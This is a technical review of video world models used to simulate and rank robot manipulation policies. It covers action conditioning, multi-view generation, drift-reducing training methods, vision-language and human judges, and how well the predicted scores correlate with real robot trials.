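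A fourth option is to treat actions as *tokens*, the units of input that a transformer network processes. In *dWorldEval*, Yaxuan Li and colleagues (2026) represent camera images, the instruction and the action chunk as one set of tokens. A single network processes them with self-attention, so every token can draw on every other. The conference version, *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, argues that other designs treat actions as passive conditions, which is one reason their videos can show a failed attempt as a success.

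ProWorld's results cast doubt on whether tokens are better in general. Wang, Yan and colleagues use the actions to set scaling parameters inside the network's layers. When they supplied the actions as tokens instead, LPIPS, a measure of perceptual error, rose from 0.170 to 0.279. The two systems differ in many other ways, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

Developers also have to decide whether the video model should receive the written instruction. In WorldEval it does, while in RoboWorld only the policy does. A video model that receives "put the banana in the box" may show the banana ending up in the box even if the arm's movements wouldn't put it there.

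### Several cameras at once

Many policies need images from a wrist camera as well as fixed cameras, so a simulator with a single view can't run them. A single view also makes the video worse. If the arm hides the gap between the fingers and a cup, the image doesn't show whether the grasp held. Guo and colleagues describe single-view models in which an object snaps into the gripper without any contact. When they generated the wrist view without the other views, its LPIPS distance rose from 0.252 to 0.345.

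The simplest way to generate several camera views is to tile them into one picture, as the Veo-based system does with its four cameras and RoboWorld does with its three. The network needs no changes because it treats the tiled picture as an ordinary frame. But the autoencoder compresses pixels on either side of a seam together as if they were neighbours in one scene, even though they come from different cameras.

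Ctrl-World avoids the seams by compressing each view separately and joining the results in the network's input, which gives the network 34,560 pieces of image to process per round (12 frames, 3 views and 960 pieces per view). ProWorld also compresses the views separately, and gives each piece four coordinates: time, height, width and camera. In their own model, Wang, Yan and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.284 with tiling, 0.127 with the views joined one after another along the time axis, and 0.107 with the camera coordinate. The Veo-based system and RoboWorld both work with tiling, so tiling may well do less harm in other models.

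### Remembering the scene and the arm

As the hand moves, objects leave the wrist camera's view, and they should be in the same place when it comes back. Ctrl-World therefore receives seven past frames, spaced one to two seconds apart, each labelled with the arm's pose at that moment. If the arm returns to an earlier pose, the wrist camera has much the same view as before, and the network can draw on the matching frame. In one example, Guo and colleagues found that the network drew strongly on the frame at zero seconds to generate the frame at four seconds, when the arm had a similar pose. Removing the memory made the average image only slightly worse, raising LPIPS on the fixed cameras from 0.091 to 0.099.

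The arm's pose is an imperfect index for past frames, because a camera can view the same bowl from two quite different poses. *Mem-World* (2026) instead indexes frames by the surfaces that the wrist camera viewed, and retrieves those that show the surfaces about to come into view. *Mem-World* reports a correlation with real performance 14.5 per cent higher than Ctrl-World's. With any index, a mistake in a stored generated frame can reappear later.

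RoboWorld, like PiL-World, computes the arm's joint readings from the commands. It starts from the recorded joint angles and adds up the commanded joint speeds. ProWorld generates the readings along with the video. One network removes noise from both, and the part that predicts the arm's position uses the video, but the video part doesn't use the predicted position. If the generated hand stops at the table, the predicted position can stop there too.

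Wang, Yan and colleagues used a separate network that infers the hand's position from video to check whether the generated video matched the predicted positions. In real recordings, the network is off by about 9 millimetres. In generated rollouts, the inferred and predicted positions differed by 14.2 millimetres more than that, and by 20.3 millimetres more when the video part of the model also drew on the position part. Even an extra 14.2 millimetres is a lot for a policy that has to close its fingers on a pen.

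### Why generated video drifts

An ordinary video model generates all the frames of a clip together, and each frame depends on later frames as well as earlier ones. That can't work in a closed loop, where the policy hasn't chosen the later actions yet, so the model has to generate the frames in order. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, let the tester adjust how many past frames the model takes and how many it generates at a time. For a video of N frames that starts from a real frame $x^0$, the generation follows

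$$p(x^{1:N} \mid x^0, a^{1:N}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x^i \mid x^{0:i-1}, a^i)$$

where $x^i$ is frame i and $a^i$ the action that leads to it. In standard training, the past frames $x^{0:i-1}$ come from a recording. In a rollout, all but the first are the model's own output. Say the model generates a cup with a slightly smeared rim. The next frame has to continue from a smeared cup, which no recording contains, so the model is more likely to go wrong again, and the cup may lose its shape within seconds. The one-step error e that developers measure on recordings therefore understates the error that applies later in a rollout.

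Several training methods are meant to reduce the mismatch between recorded and generated histories. *Teacher forcing*, the standard method just described, uses clean recorded frames as the history. The past frames, the action and the next frame all come from the same recording, so the model learns accurately what each action does. However, it gets no practice continuing from flawed frames.

*Diffusion forcing* gives each frame in the training clip its own random noise level, and the network learns to continue the video from noisy frames. This is quick to train, but random noise doesn't look much like the model's own mistakes, such as a cup that is a centimetre out of place.

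*Self forcing* trains a model on histories it has generated itself. This matches the conditions of a rollout, but training is slow because the frames have to be generated one after another. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the recorded actions and outcomes may not fit the generated history. Suppose the gripper closes on a cup and then lifts it in the recording, but closes beside the cup in the model's version. The next recorded action is still "lift", and the recorded outcome is a cup in the air, so training on that combination teaches the model that a missed grasp can still lift the cup.

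### Step Forcing

Jeon and colleagues propose Step Forcing, a training method that exposes the model to its own errors while keeping the history close to the recording. The model generates each frame in four denoising steps, and training uses the same four noise levels.

1. The program takes a recorded clip with its actions. For each frame separately, it picks a noise level of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and mixes in that much noise.
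2. The network runs once on the whole clip and moves each frame one level down, for example from 0.5 to 0.25. The weights do not learn from this run.
3. With probability p, the program skips this move and keeps the noisy recorded frame. This is an *anchor step*.
4. The network runs again on the resulting frames and predicts each clean frame, using the earlier frames in the same imperfect state as its history.
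5. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded clean frames.

For a frame that starts at noise level $t_k$, steps 2 and 4 are

$$\hat{x}_{k-1} = x_k - (t_k - t_{k-1})\,v(x_k, t_k, h, a), \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{x}_{k-1} - t_{k-1}\,v(\hat{x}_{k-1}, t_{k-1}, \hat{h}, a)$$

where h is the history of noisy recorded frames and ĥ the history after the one-step move. In the earlier example, the network should estimate 0.8 at t = 0.5. If it estimates 0.6 instead, step 2 arrives at 0.45 when it should arrive at 0.40. In step 4 the network receives 0.45 at noise level 0.25, and to reach the clean value of 0.2 it now has to output 1.0. Training therefore teaches it to correct the error that it has just made. The network processes the whole clip in parallel, so the method needs only two runs per training step.

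The anchor steps keep some training cases where the history comes straight from the recording and fits the action. Step Forcing still leaves a gap between training and long rollouts, because every training history is at most one denoising step away from a recording, and a history that has drifted for 20 seconds can be much further away.

Jeon and colleagues first compared the methods on BAIR Robot Pushing, a set of 43,264 short training clips of a robot arm, at only 64 by 64 pixels. They trained small models on 15-frame windows. Each model then generated 29 frames from one real frame and the recorded actions, so about half of the frames lay beyond the 15-frame training length. FVD in the table measures the distance between sets of generated and real videos in the features of a video-recognition network. Lower is better in every column.

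| Method | Time per training step | LPIPS, frames 1–14 | LPIPS, frames 15–29 | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 180 ms | 0.055 | 0.106 | 17.7 |
| Diffusion forcing | 86 ms | 0.069 | 0.112 | 22.5 |
| Self forcing | 2,400 ms | 0.055 | 0.108 | 21.3 |
| Step Forcing | 122 ms | 0.053 | 0.077 | 19.3 |

Step Forcing is barely ahead on the early frames and clearly ahead on the later ones, where drift should show. It used four denoising steps, while teacher forcing and diffusion forcing used eight. However, teacher forcing has the better FVD. Diffusion forcing came last on LPIPS even in the later frames, although it is designed to make models robust to imperfect histories. Jeon and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves and had to adapt self forcing to a very small model, so the self forcing result may not carry over to larger ones.

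Ablations of Step Forcing support the paper's argument about actions. Without the one-step move, LPIPS on the later frames rose from 0.077 to 0.140. Without the anchor steps it rose to 0.333, far worse than any of the older methods. Removing the anchors also did more harm on DROID's wrist camera, where FVD rose from 231 to 294, compared with 259 without the one-step move.

### Speed and length

RoboWorld starts from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. Jeon and colleagues trained it on DROID for 160,000 steps with diffusion forcing and another 40,000 with Step Forcing. They also changed the network's attention so that each frame depends only on earlier ones, which lets the model store and reuse its calculations for past frames. With four denoising steps each, RoboWorld generates 15.3 frames a second, while Ctrl-World, which has to recompute its history, generates 5.7.

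Jeon and colleagues compared the two models on 20-second videos of recorded actions. RoboWorld's LPIPS was about 0.295, while Ctrl-World's was 0.392 with four steps and 0.321 with 50. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) addresses the same drift by training Ctrl-World further with reinforcement learning on multi-step rollouts. The resulting model reached an LPIPS of 0.341 with four steps and had slightly lower pixel error than RoboWorld.

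DROID video runs at 15 frames a second, so RoboWorld generates an attempt about as fast as a robot would perform it. Its advantage over a real robot is that many copies can run at once. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 attempts of 30 seconds each, or about 35 hours of video, in 100 GPU-hours, including the time the policies took to choose their actions.

RoboWorld discards old frames to keep its speed constant. In closed loop, its history covers 77 frames, or about five seconds, whereas Ctrl-World's seven widely spaced frames reach back 7 to 14 seconds. An object hidden from all the cameras for longer than a model's history no longer appears in that model's input.

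The length of an attempt also varies between systems. The Veo-based simulator runs for eight seconds, which is enough to pick up one object and put it down but leaves little time to try again after a miss. Guo and colleagues ran Ctrl-World for 20 one-second rounds. Many of the harder ProWorld tasks last over half a minute and take more than 80 exchanges between the policy and the world model.

The Interactive World Simulator runs for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card, at 128 by 128 pixels. Its network needs only a few denoising steps, is trained with a little noise added to the history, and discards old frames. Wang, Syed and colleagues compared it with real recordings over only 19.2 seconds, where its LPIPS was 0.051 against 0.163 for the best rival. For the ten-minute runs, they offer example videos, which can show that the picture stays sharp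 but not that objects end up where the real ones would.

Ma, Wang and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that consistency over long rollouts matters more for evaluation than realism over short ones. A long rollout can break down at any point, but the risk is highest when the robot touches an object. Jeon and colleagues found that RoboWorld's scenes were typically stable until the robot touched an object, which might then change shape or fall apart. Quevedo and colleagues found that their model reproduced the arm's movements well but was much worse at simulating the objects.

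## Who decides whether a generated attempt succeeded?

A physics simulator stores the position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether a cube is in a box. A video world model normally outputs only images, so a judge has to score them. Developers have used people, vision-language models and extra outputs of the world model as the judge.

### People

The Gemini Robotics Team had people score its rollouts, which is manageable because running every policy once on every combination of scene and instruction gives 640 videos, or about 85 minutes of footage. One person would need 35 hours to watch the rollouts that Jeon and colleagues generated with RoboWorld. For GigaWorld-1, Ma and colleagues had three annotators score every complete attempt, while a fourth, more senior one made random spot checks. They generated 324,000 segments, at up to 30 per attempt, which would mean at least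 10,800 attempts and more than 32,000 viewings.

These annotators scored each rollout from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the real attempt. A rollout scored 3 if it ended the same way and the video was clean, and 2 if it ended the same way but objects distorted or the arm strayed. It scored 1 if it ended differently but the video stayed stable, and 0 if the video was also unstable. A rollout in which the robot drops the banana can therefore score 3 if the real robot dropped it too. The scale rates the world model, and annotators can't use it to score a policy that has no real trials.

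### Vision-language models

When a person doesn't judge the rollout, a vision-language model usually does. The program gives the model some frames of the rollout, the instruction, and a description of success, and asks whether the attempt succeeded. In WorldGym (Quevedo and colleagues) and WorldEval, the model answers only yes or no.

Such a judge can often be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, judged generated rollouts of four simulated tasks. It was right 79 per cent of the time on the shortest task, lifting a cube, 71 per cent on moving a can to a bin, 68 per cent on fitting a nut over a rod, and 66 per cent on assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it.

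Some of these errors came from frame sampling. When the video went wrong between two sampled frames, the judge missed it and scored the attempt as a success. An artefact lasting 0.3 seconds falls between frames 70 per cent of the time at one frame a second, and 40 per cent of the time at two. This matters most for grasps. When a cup jumps into a gripper that missed it, the jump is the only evidence of the error, and every later frame shows a normal-looking lift. Gemini also made the opposite error, sometimes counting a late glitch against an attempt that had already succeeded, even though its prompt told it to ignore everything after the task was complete.

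RoboWorld uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each rollout from 0 to 5. Jeon and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on about 100 rollouts and found that GPT-4o's were about one point higher on average. In some cases it gave a 4 or a 5 to a video in which the scene had hardly changed, and described the task as completed when it wasn't. The one-point gap could come from scoring every rollout slightly too high, or from giving one rollout in five a 5 instead of a 0. The second would be far worse for anyone relying on single verdicts. Even a uniform increase would bring the best policies' scores closer together, because the scale stops at 5.

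The scoring procedure may add to this leniency. GPT-4o receives 30 frames per rollout in two batches of 15 and scores each batch separately, and the higher score counts. If the judge had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a success in each batch, a failed rollout would have a 19 per cent chance of passing.

Ma and colleagues used human scores to train Qwen3-VL, an open model with eight billion parameters, as a judge that outputs the 0-to-3 score with a short written rationale. The rationale contains many more words than the score, so ordinary training would mostly have improved the rationale's wording. They therefore gave the score a weight of 8 in training, the formatting a weight of 1, and the words of the rationale as little as 0.05.

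On more than 5,000 videos, this judge gave exactly the same score as people 87.8 per cent of the time and came within one level 99.2 per cent of the time. Scores of 1 and 2 mean opposite outcomes, though, so the second figure includes videos where the judge got the outcome wrong. Without the judge's training, Qwen3-VL's ratings of how physically plausible the contacts looked correlated slightly negatively with people's scores.

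The scores are also bunched together. Quadratic weighted kappa compares the judge's squared errors with those it would make if its scores were shuffled at random, so a shuffled judge gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. This judge gets 0.73. Together with its average squared error of 0.147, that implies the scores have a standard deviation of only about half a level. A judge that gave every video the most common score would therefore match people on roughly half of the videos or more. The trained judge is clearly better than that, but its 87.8 per cent is less impressive than it would be if the scores were spread evenly. Ma and colleagues still recommend that people check uncertain cases.

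### From judge errors to success rates

Suppose a policy truly succeeds in a share p of its generated rollouts, where "truly" means according to a careful viewer of the video. If the judge marks a share u of the successes correctly and a share v of the failures correctly, the success rate it reports is

$$S = u\,p + (1-v)(1-p) = (1-v) + (u+v-1)\,p$$

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90 per cent of successes and 80 per cent of failures. If a policy's true success rate is 30 per cent, the judge passes 27 of every 100 rollouts correctly and 14 wrongly, for a measured rate of 41 per cent. If the true rate is 60 per cent, it passes 54 correctly and 8 wrongly, for a measured rate of 62 per cent. The gap between the two policies shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21.

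| True rate | Reported rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | +11 |
| 60% | 62% | +2 |
| 90% | 83% | −7 |

This judge overestimates the success rates of weak policies and underestimates those of strong ones, with the crossover at 67 per cent. But the formula is linear in p, so if u and v are the same for every policy, the ranking and the Pearson correlation don't change, apart from random noise. This probably explains why Gemini's poor verdicts lowered its correlations so little. On the tool-hanging task, where Gemini was right only 66 per cent of the time, predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.79 with those in the reference simulator, compared with 0.83 when people judged the same videos. MMRV was almost the same with either judge.

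The smaller gap makes policies harder to tell apart. With a perfect judge, a tester needs about 39 rollouts per policy to distinguish 30 per cent from 60 per cent, by the usual statistical standards. With the judge in the example, the tester needs about 85. A judge that is right 66 per cent of the time on both successes and failures would shrink the gap to under 10 percentage points, and the tester would need about 420. This may be acceptable, since generated rollouts take little effort to produce.

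Extra rollouts don't help if the judge's error rates differ between policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 40 per cent of the time and policy B succeeds 50 per cent. When A fails, it usually sets the cup down right beside the plate, and the judge catches only 60 per cent of its failures. When B fails, it goes to the wrong object, and the judge catches 95 per cent of its failures. If the judge passes 90 per cent of both policies' successes, it reports success rates of 60 per cent for A and 48 per cent for B, ranking the worse policy higher. Detecting this takes human labels on a sample of each policy's rollouts, because accuracy pooled across policies would hide the difference.

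### When the video breaks

Sometimes the policy acts correctly but the world model ruins the attempt, for example by making a banana vanish on its way to the bowl. A yes-or-no judge has to call this a failure, which counts the world model's mistake against the policy. The prompts given to Gemini listed blurred video and objects that change shape as grounds for failure, as well as the case in which "the eggplant turns into carrot".

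Jeon and colleagues designed RoboWorld's rubric to give the policy credit for what it achieved before the break:

| Score | What the rollout shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task, and the result holds across neighbouring frames |
| 4 | The robot handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the video breaks while it is handling the object |
| 3 | The video breaks at the moment of contact |
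| 2 | The robot approaches the object but doesn't touch it |
| 1 | The video breaks during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

They also tell GPT-4o to judge progress only from the two fixed cameras and to check the wrist camera only for breaks, because the wrist view has the most artefacts.

On the eight policies tested, the rubric's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with real-world rankings, compared with 0.922 for plain success rates. The rubric's correlation was lower, at 0.862, when GPT-4o could also use the wrist camera to judge success. With eight policies, swapping two adjacent policies in the ranking changes the correlation by about 0.024, so the rubric's advantage over plain success rates amounts to about two such swaps. The rubric also had a higher Pearson correlation than plain success rates, at 0.989 against 0.901 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.944 against 0.876 with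 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

It is less clear that the rubric separates a policy's mistakes from the world model's. A broken video gets partial credit only if the judge notices the break, and GPT-4o sometimes credits robots that have done nothing. The table below applies the rubric to four invented cases. In the first three, the policy would have succeeded if the video had not broken. In the fourth, the policy itself missed the object.

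| Case | Fair score | Break detected | Break missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object vanishes while the robot carries it | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Object falls apart at first touch | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Object vanishes during the approach | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gripper misses, object jumps into it and reaches the bowl | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |

In the first three cases, detecting the break never raises the policy's score, and it lowers the score in two of them. A policy whose target vanishes during the approach gets a 1, while one that reaches towards the object without touching it gets a 2. In the last case, the policy scores higher than it should even if the judge detects the jump, and gets full marks if the judge misses it. This case is the most worrying because generated video tends to show missed grasps as lifts.

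The rubric's advantage may therefore come mostly from rewarding partial progress, and little from identifying broken videos. The ablations don't test this, because they replace the whole rubric or change the cameras and never remove only the break levels. Partial credit also changes what the score means. A policy that always picks up the object but never puts it in the right place would average 4 out of 5 with a success rate of zero. A policy that completes half of its tasks and does something irrelevant in the rest would average 2.5. A developer choosing a policy to train further might reasonably prefer the first, but someone about to install a robot would not.

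Another option is to discard broken videos and generate new ones. This has its own bias, because RoboWorld's scenes mostly break when the robot touches something. A policy that seldom reaches the object would keep nearly all its rollouts, while one that usually reaches it would lose many, especially the difficult ones.

### The world model as its own judge

The world model can also output a verdict itself. In dWorldEval it estimates the robot's progress on the task along with the next images. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, added a small network, called a reward head, to NVIDIA's video model Cosmos-Predict 2. The head receives the compressed frames that the model has just generated, before they become pictures, and outputs a number for each step. They trained both parts together with the loss

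$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat r_t - r_t)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ is the usual video-generation loss, $\hat r_t$ is the head's output at step t, $r_t$ is the recorded label (1 for success, 0 otherwise), and λ sets how much the labels count. A rollout passes if the head's output exceeds 0.9. Raising this threshold would let fewer failures through but reject more successes.

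To test the head, Liu and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the world model, 50 samples for each of eight tasks, and checked whether its verdict matched what had really happened. It matched in 76 to 94 per cent of samples, depending on the task, with an average of 87 per cent. On three of the tasks they also showed the generated frames to Qwen3-VL without any special training:

| Task | Reward head | Qwen3-VL | Video itself shows the right outcome |
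|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated task 1 | 88% | 84% | 92% |
| Simulated task 2 | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| Real robot, placing a cup | 94% | 84% | 90% |

With 50 samples, the four-point difference on the first task could easily be chance, but the gap between 90 and 58 on the second is too large for that. These figures combine errors in the video with errors in judging it, since a judge that reads a wrong video correctly will still disagree with reality. On the second task the video was wrong 10 per cent of the time, so Qwen3-VL must have misread at least 32 per cent of the videos.

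The reward head takes almost no extra computing, and training it with the video model also improved the video. When the video model was trained without the head, the share of videos showing the right outcome fell from 92 to 68 per cent on the first task and from 90 to 70 per cent on the second. But the head needs about 50 recordings of successes and 50 of failures for every new task, and it is not independent of the model it judges. If the gripper closes beside the cup and the world model generates a lift anyway, the head has to judge the attempt from compressed frames of a lift. The head also did worst on the two tasks where the video was most often wrong. A separate judge has at least some chance of detecting that the cup jumped.

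A weak judge can still be useful for training. Liu and colleagues trained a policy inside the world model on the second task, using rewards from a newer Qwen model. The policy's success rate rose from 73.9 to 88.0 per cent, compared with 91.9 per cent when the rewards came from the reward head.

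## How well do the scores rank real policies?

Most published comparisons between world models and real robots involve three to eight policies, or several saved versions of a few policies. In nearly all of them, the evaluator ranks the policies in roughly the right order, and several report correlations above 0.9. Predicted success rates are less accurate, and some systems overestimate them while others underestimate them.

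### Published policies on a few short tasks

Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, tested published policies on tasks from Bridge, a public collection of recordings from a small tabletop arm. They took the real success rates from per-task results that OpenVLA's developers had already published. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeats the test with other world models, describes a setup of three policies and 17 tasks, with 10 starting images per task. One full pass therefore takes 510 generated attempts, each 40 frames long. In the original test, GPT-4o judged each attempt five times from just three of those frames.

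According to Papernotes' summary of *WorldGym*, the predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.78. Quevedo and colleagues compared an earlier version of the system with a physics simulator and found that it underestimated the policy whose attempts were in its training data and overestimated actions unlike those in the data. It still ranked the policies correctly, but errors of this kind favour unfamiliar policies over familiar ones, and a larger error could reverse a close ranking.

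In *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models*, Tseng, Gu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the Bridge set-up with a real robot. They compared OpenVLA with two sizes of Octo, another open policy, on lifting a carrot, a pot, an eggplant and a cup. For their world model, they trained NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 further on the Bridge recordings and 300 more from their own lab. Predicted and real performance correlated positively, but three policies are too few to show how strong the correlation is.

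Tseng and colleagues' tests against a physics simulator are more informative because they could vary the world model's training data. The best version had correlations between 0.83 and 0.88 on four tasks. Its training data included human demonstrations, which nearly always succeed, and attempts by other policies, which they excluded from the test. When they trained on the demonstrations alone, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.51 on fitting a nut over a rod and from 0.83 to 0.50 on hanging up a tool. On lifting a cube it fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, but the MMRV rose from 0.015 to 0.222, which means the evaluator had begun to misorder policies that were far apart in performance.

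Wang and colleagues tested their Interactive World Simulator on a two-armed robot with four kinds of policy, each saved at several points in its training. They used four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate, and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray. Every version of every policy started from the same 20 layouts per task in the simulator and on the robot. Scores included partial credit, such as one point for grasping the mug and another for placing it. Simulator and robot scores had a correlation between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the task. On every task except pushing the T-shaped block, policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than on the robot.

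The 20 layouts resembled the simulator's training data, so the test covers only familiar situations. The results are also noisy. With 20 attempts, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds about half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

### Versions of a company's own policy

Robot developers spend more time choosing between versions of their own policy than between other people's. *1X World Model: Evaluating Bits, not Atoms* (2025) describes how 1X, a humanoid robot maker, uses a world model to choose between versions of its own policy. The model generates video of an attempt and estimates whether it succeeds. 1X grades the model by *alignment*, the share of recorded attempts held back from training whose outcomes it predicts correctly. The recordings contain equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

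Alignment rose as 1X added recordings of the task being tested, and also when it added recordings of other tasks. On a task of moving objects between shelves, it went from 63 to 71 per cent when 1X added a much larger set of recordings in which a robot dropped objects into a slot. The most useful recordings were attempts by the robots' own policies, especially the failures, which fits what Tseng and colleagues found. Failures that human operators staged on purpose didn't help much, because they looked different from real policy failures.

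1X calculates that 70 per cent alignment is enough to pick the better of two checkpoints 90 per cent of the time when their real success rates differ by 15 points. That is plausible with enough generated attempts. If the model is wrong equally often about successes and failures, the 15-point gap shrinks to 6 points in the model's scores, and about 230 attempts per checkpoint would be enough to pick the better one 90 per cent of the time.

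For the real half of the comparison, operators run the robot without knowing which policy is in control. In the slot task, the robot works for ten minutes and gets the score

$$\frac{\text{successes} - 3 \times \text{resets} + 0.3 \times \text{attempts}}{\text{attempts}}$$

so one reset by a human wipes out three successes. The world model predicts a plain success rate, and the two scales can't be compared directly. 1X reports that a checkpoint with a clearly higher predicted score is also likely to do better on the robot, though not by the same margin.

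Comparing two designs over many checkpoints gives a stronger signal than comparing two single checkpoints. 1X compared two ways of choosing the robot's final action on four policy architectures. The predicted difference was small each time but always favoured the same option, which generally did better on real robots too. If the options were equally good, all four predictions would agree by chance one time in eight, so their agreement is only suggestive.

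The Gemini Robotics Team ran the largest comparison of this kind, with more than 1,600 real trials. All eight policies were variants of one model, Gemini Robotics On-Device. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction varied the objects' positions and the clutter on the table, and some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in Spanish. The evaluator ranked the policies accurately on these combinations, but the success rates it predicted were too low, whereas those predicted by the Interactive World Simulator were too high.

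### Scenes altered with an image editor

The Gemini team also compared policies in scenes unlike the training data. They gave the overhead camera's picture to an image editor (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) with a written description of the change. A version of Veo 2 then generated the matching views from the other three cameras, and the rollout started from there. The changes were of four kinds:

- a red, green or blue cloth on the table,
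- a small plush toy, 3 to 4 inches long, as a distraction,
- a large plush toy, 10 to 12 inches long,
- an unfamiliar object to pick up, such as a toy jeep or a teacup, with the instruction changed to match.

To check the predictions, the team bought or found the same kinds of objects, rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could, and ran five of the policies on the real robot.

The evaluator correctly ranked the four changes by how much they hurt the policy that did best in ordinary scenes. Plush toys of either size did the least harm, the cloth did more, and the unfamiliar object did the most. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, and the predictions were again too low.

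The team then compared the five policies with each other under each change. Agreement was strong for the cloth and the plush toys. With unfamiliar objects, all five policies did badly, which left little difference for the evaluator to detect. That is a pity, because unfamiliar objects are where a developer would most like to know which policy is better. (The team also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour, which is a different test from ranking.)

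### RoboArena

Two more recent studies save labour by using real trials from RoboArena, a public leaderboard that Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues set up in 2025, instead of running their own. Laboratories at several universities have the same type of arm as in the DROID recordings. A tester at any of them picks a scene and an instruction, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which one did better. The leaderboard combines these verdicts into one score per policy.

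A standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy i a strength $\theta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

and finds the strengths that fit the verdicts best. Scores of this kind don't reveal how often a policy succeeds. Suppose a tester prefers whichever policy completes the task and calls a tie otherwise. If policy A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and policy B 80 per cent, A wins 18 per cent of the comparisons and B wins 8 per cent. If A succeeds 20 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, A again wins 18 per cent and B 8 per cent. The leaderboard would put A and B the same distance apart in both cases, though only in the first would anybody want to install either of them.

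For RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues ran 30-second rollouts of eight publicly available policies from the starting images of real RoboArena attempts, and had GPT-4o score the results on the 0-to-5 rubric. The scores from all 4,186 rollouts, about 520 per policy, had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. The correlation was lower with fewer rollouts.

Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Runway, a company that develops video generators, in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*. They also used eight RoboArena policies, with 1,450 rollouts. About ten people rated each rollout on how far the robot got with its task, giving more than 16,000 ratings. The policies' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with their progress in RoboArena's real attempts, and an MMRV of 0.033. The ratings correctly identified the best and worst policies, and all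 the ranking mistakes were among the other six.

The MMRV is an average over policies, although Runway's announcement describes it as the worst ranking error between any pair of policies and calls it negligible. With eight policies, a single swap of two whose real scores differ by 13 points would also produce 0.033 if every other pair were ranked correctly.

Each study tested eight policies, and the two sets are much the same. Both include π0.5 and policies built on PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model. Both results are good, but a study of new policies would add more than a third study on the leaderboard.

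*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, a workshop version of the RoboWorld paper by Jeon, Ye and colleagues, calls the system WorldArena and reports 4,188 rollouts with the same correlations. That system is unrelated to the WorldArena benchmark of Shang and colleagues, which compares different groups' world models. The benchmark's successor, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), includes a test of how well policies learn inside each world model.

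### The comparisons side by side

In the table, r is the Pearson correlation, and the last column shows whether the predicted success rates or task scores were too high or too low.

| Evaluator | Robot | Policies | Real trials | Generated attempts | Judge | Agreement | Error in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym, Bridge tasks | Small single arm | 3 | Published rates for 17 tasks | 510 | GPT-4o | r = 0.78 | In an earlier version, too low for familiar actions, too high for unfamiliar ones |
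| Cosmos-Predict2, Bridge tasks | Small single arm | 3 | 4 lifting tasks | Same tasks | Vision-language model | Positive | Not reported |
| Interactive World Simulator | Two arms | 4 kinds, several versions each | 20 per version and task | 20 per version and task | Task score with partial credit | r = 0.85 to 0.99 by task | Slightly too high on 3 of 4 tasks |
| 1X World Model | Humanoid | Many checkpoints | Ten-minute blind runs | Not reported | The world model itself | Higher prediction usually means better policy | Different scales |
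| Veo, ordinary scenes | Two arms | 8 | 640 of over 1,600 | 640 | People | Accurate ranking | Too low |
| Veo, four kinds of changed scene | Two arms | 1 | Part of the remainder | Paired with real scenes | People | r = 0.86, MMRV 0.06 | Too low |
| RoboWorld | Single arm | 8 | RoboArena | 4,186 | GPT-4o, 0 to 5 | r = 0.989 | Leaderboard has no success rates |
| Runway | Single arm | 8 | RoboArena | 1,450 | About ten people each | r = 0.95, MMRV 0.033 | Not tested |

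### What eight policies can show

Every correlation in the table comes from a limited number of policies or tasks, and a different selection would have given a different number. The usual way to estimate how different is Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity z with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

For RoboWorld, the correlation r = 0.989 becomes z = 2.60 under the Fisher transformation. With N = 8 policies, the 95 per cent margin is 0.88, so the limits for z are 1.72 and 3.48. Converting them back gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for r of 0.94 to 1.00.

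| Result | r | N | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld, rubric score | 0.989 | 8 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Runway, human ratings | 0.95 | 8 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| RoboWorld, plain success rate | 0.901 | 8 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| Veo, one policy under four changes | 0.86 | 4 | −0.58 to 1.00 |

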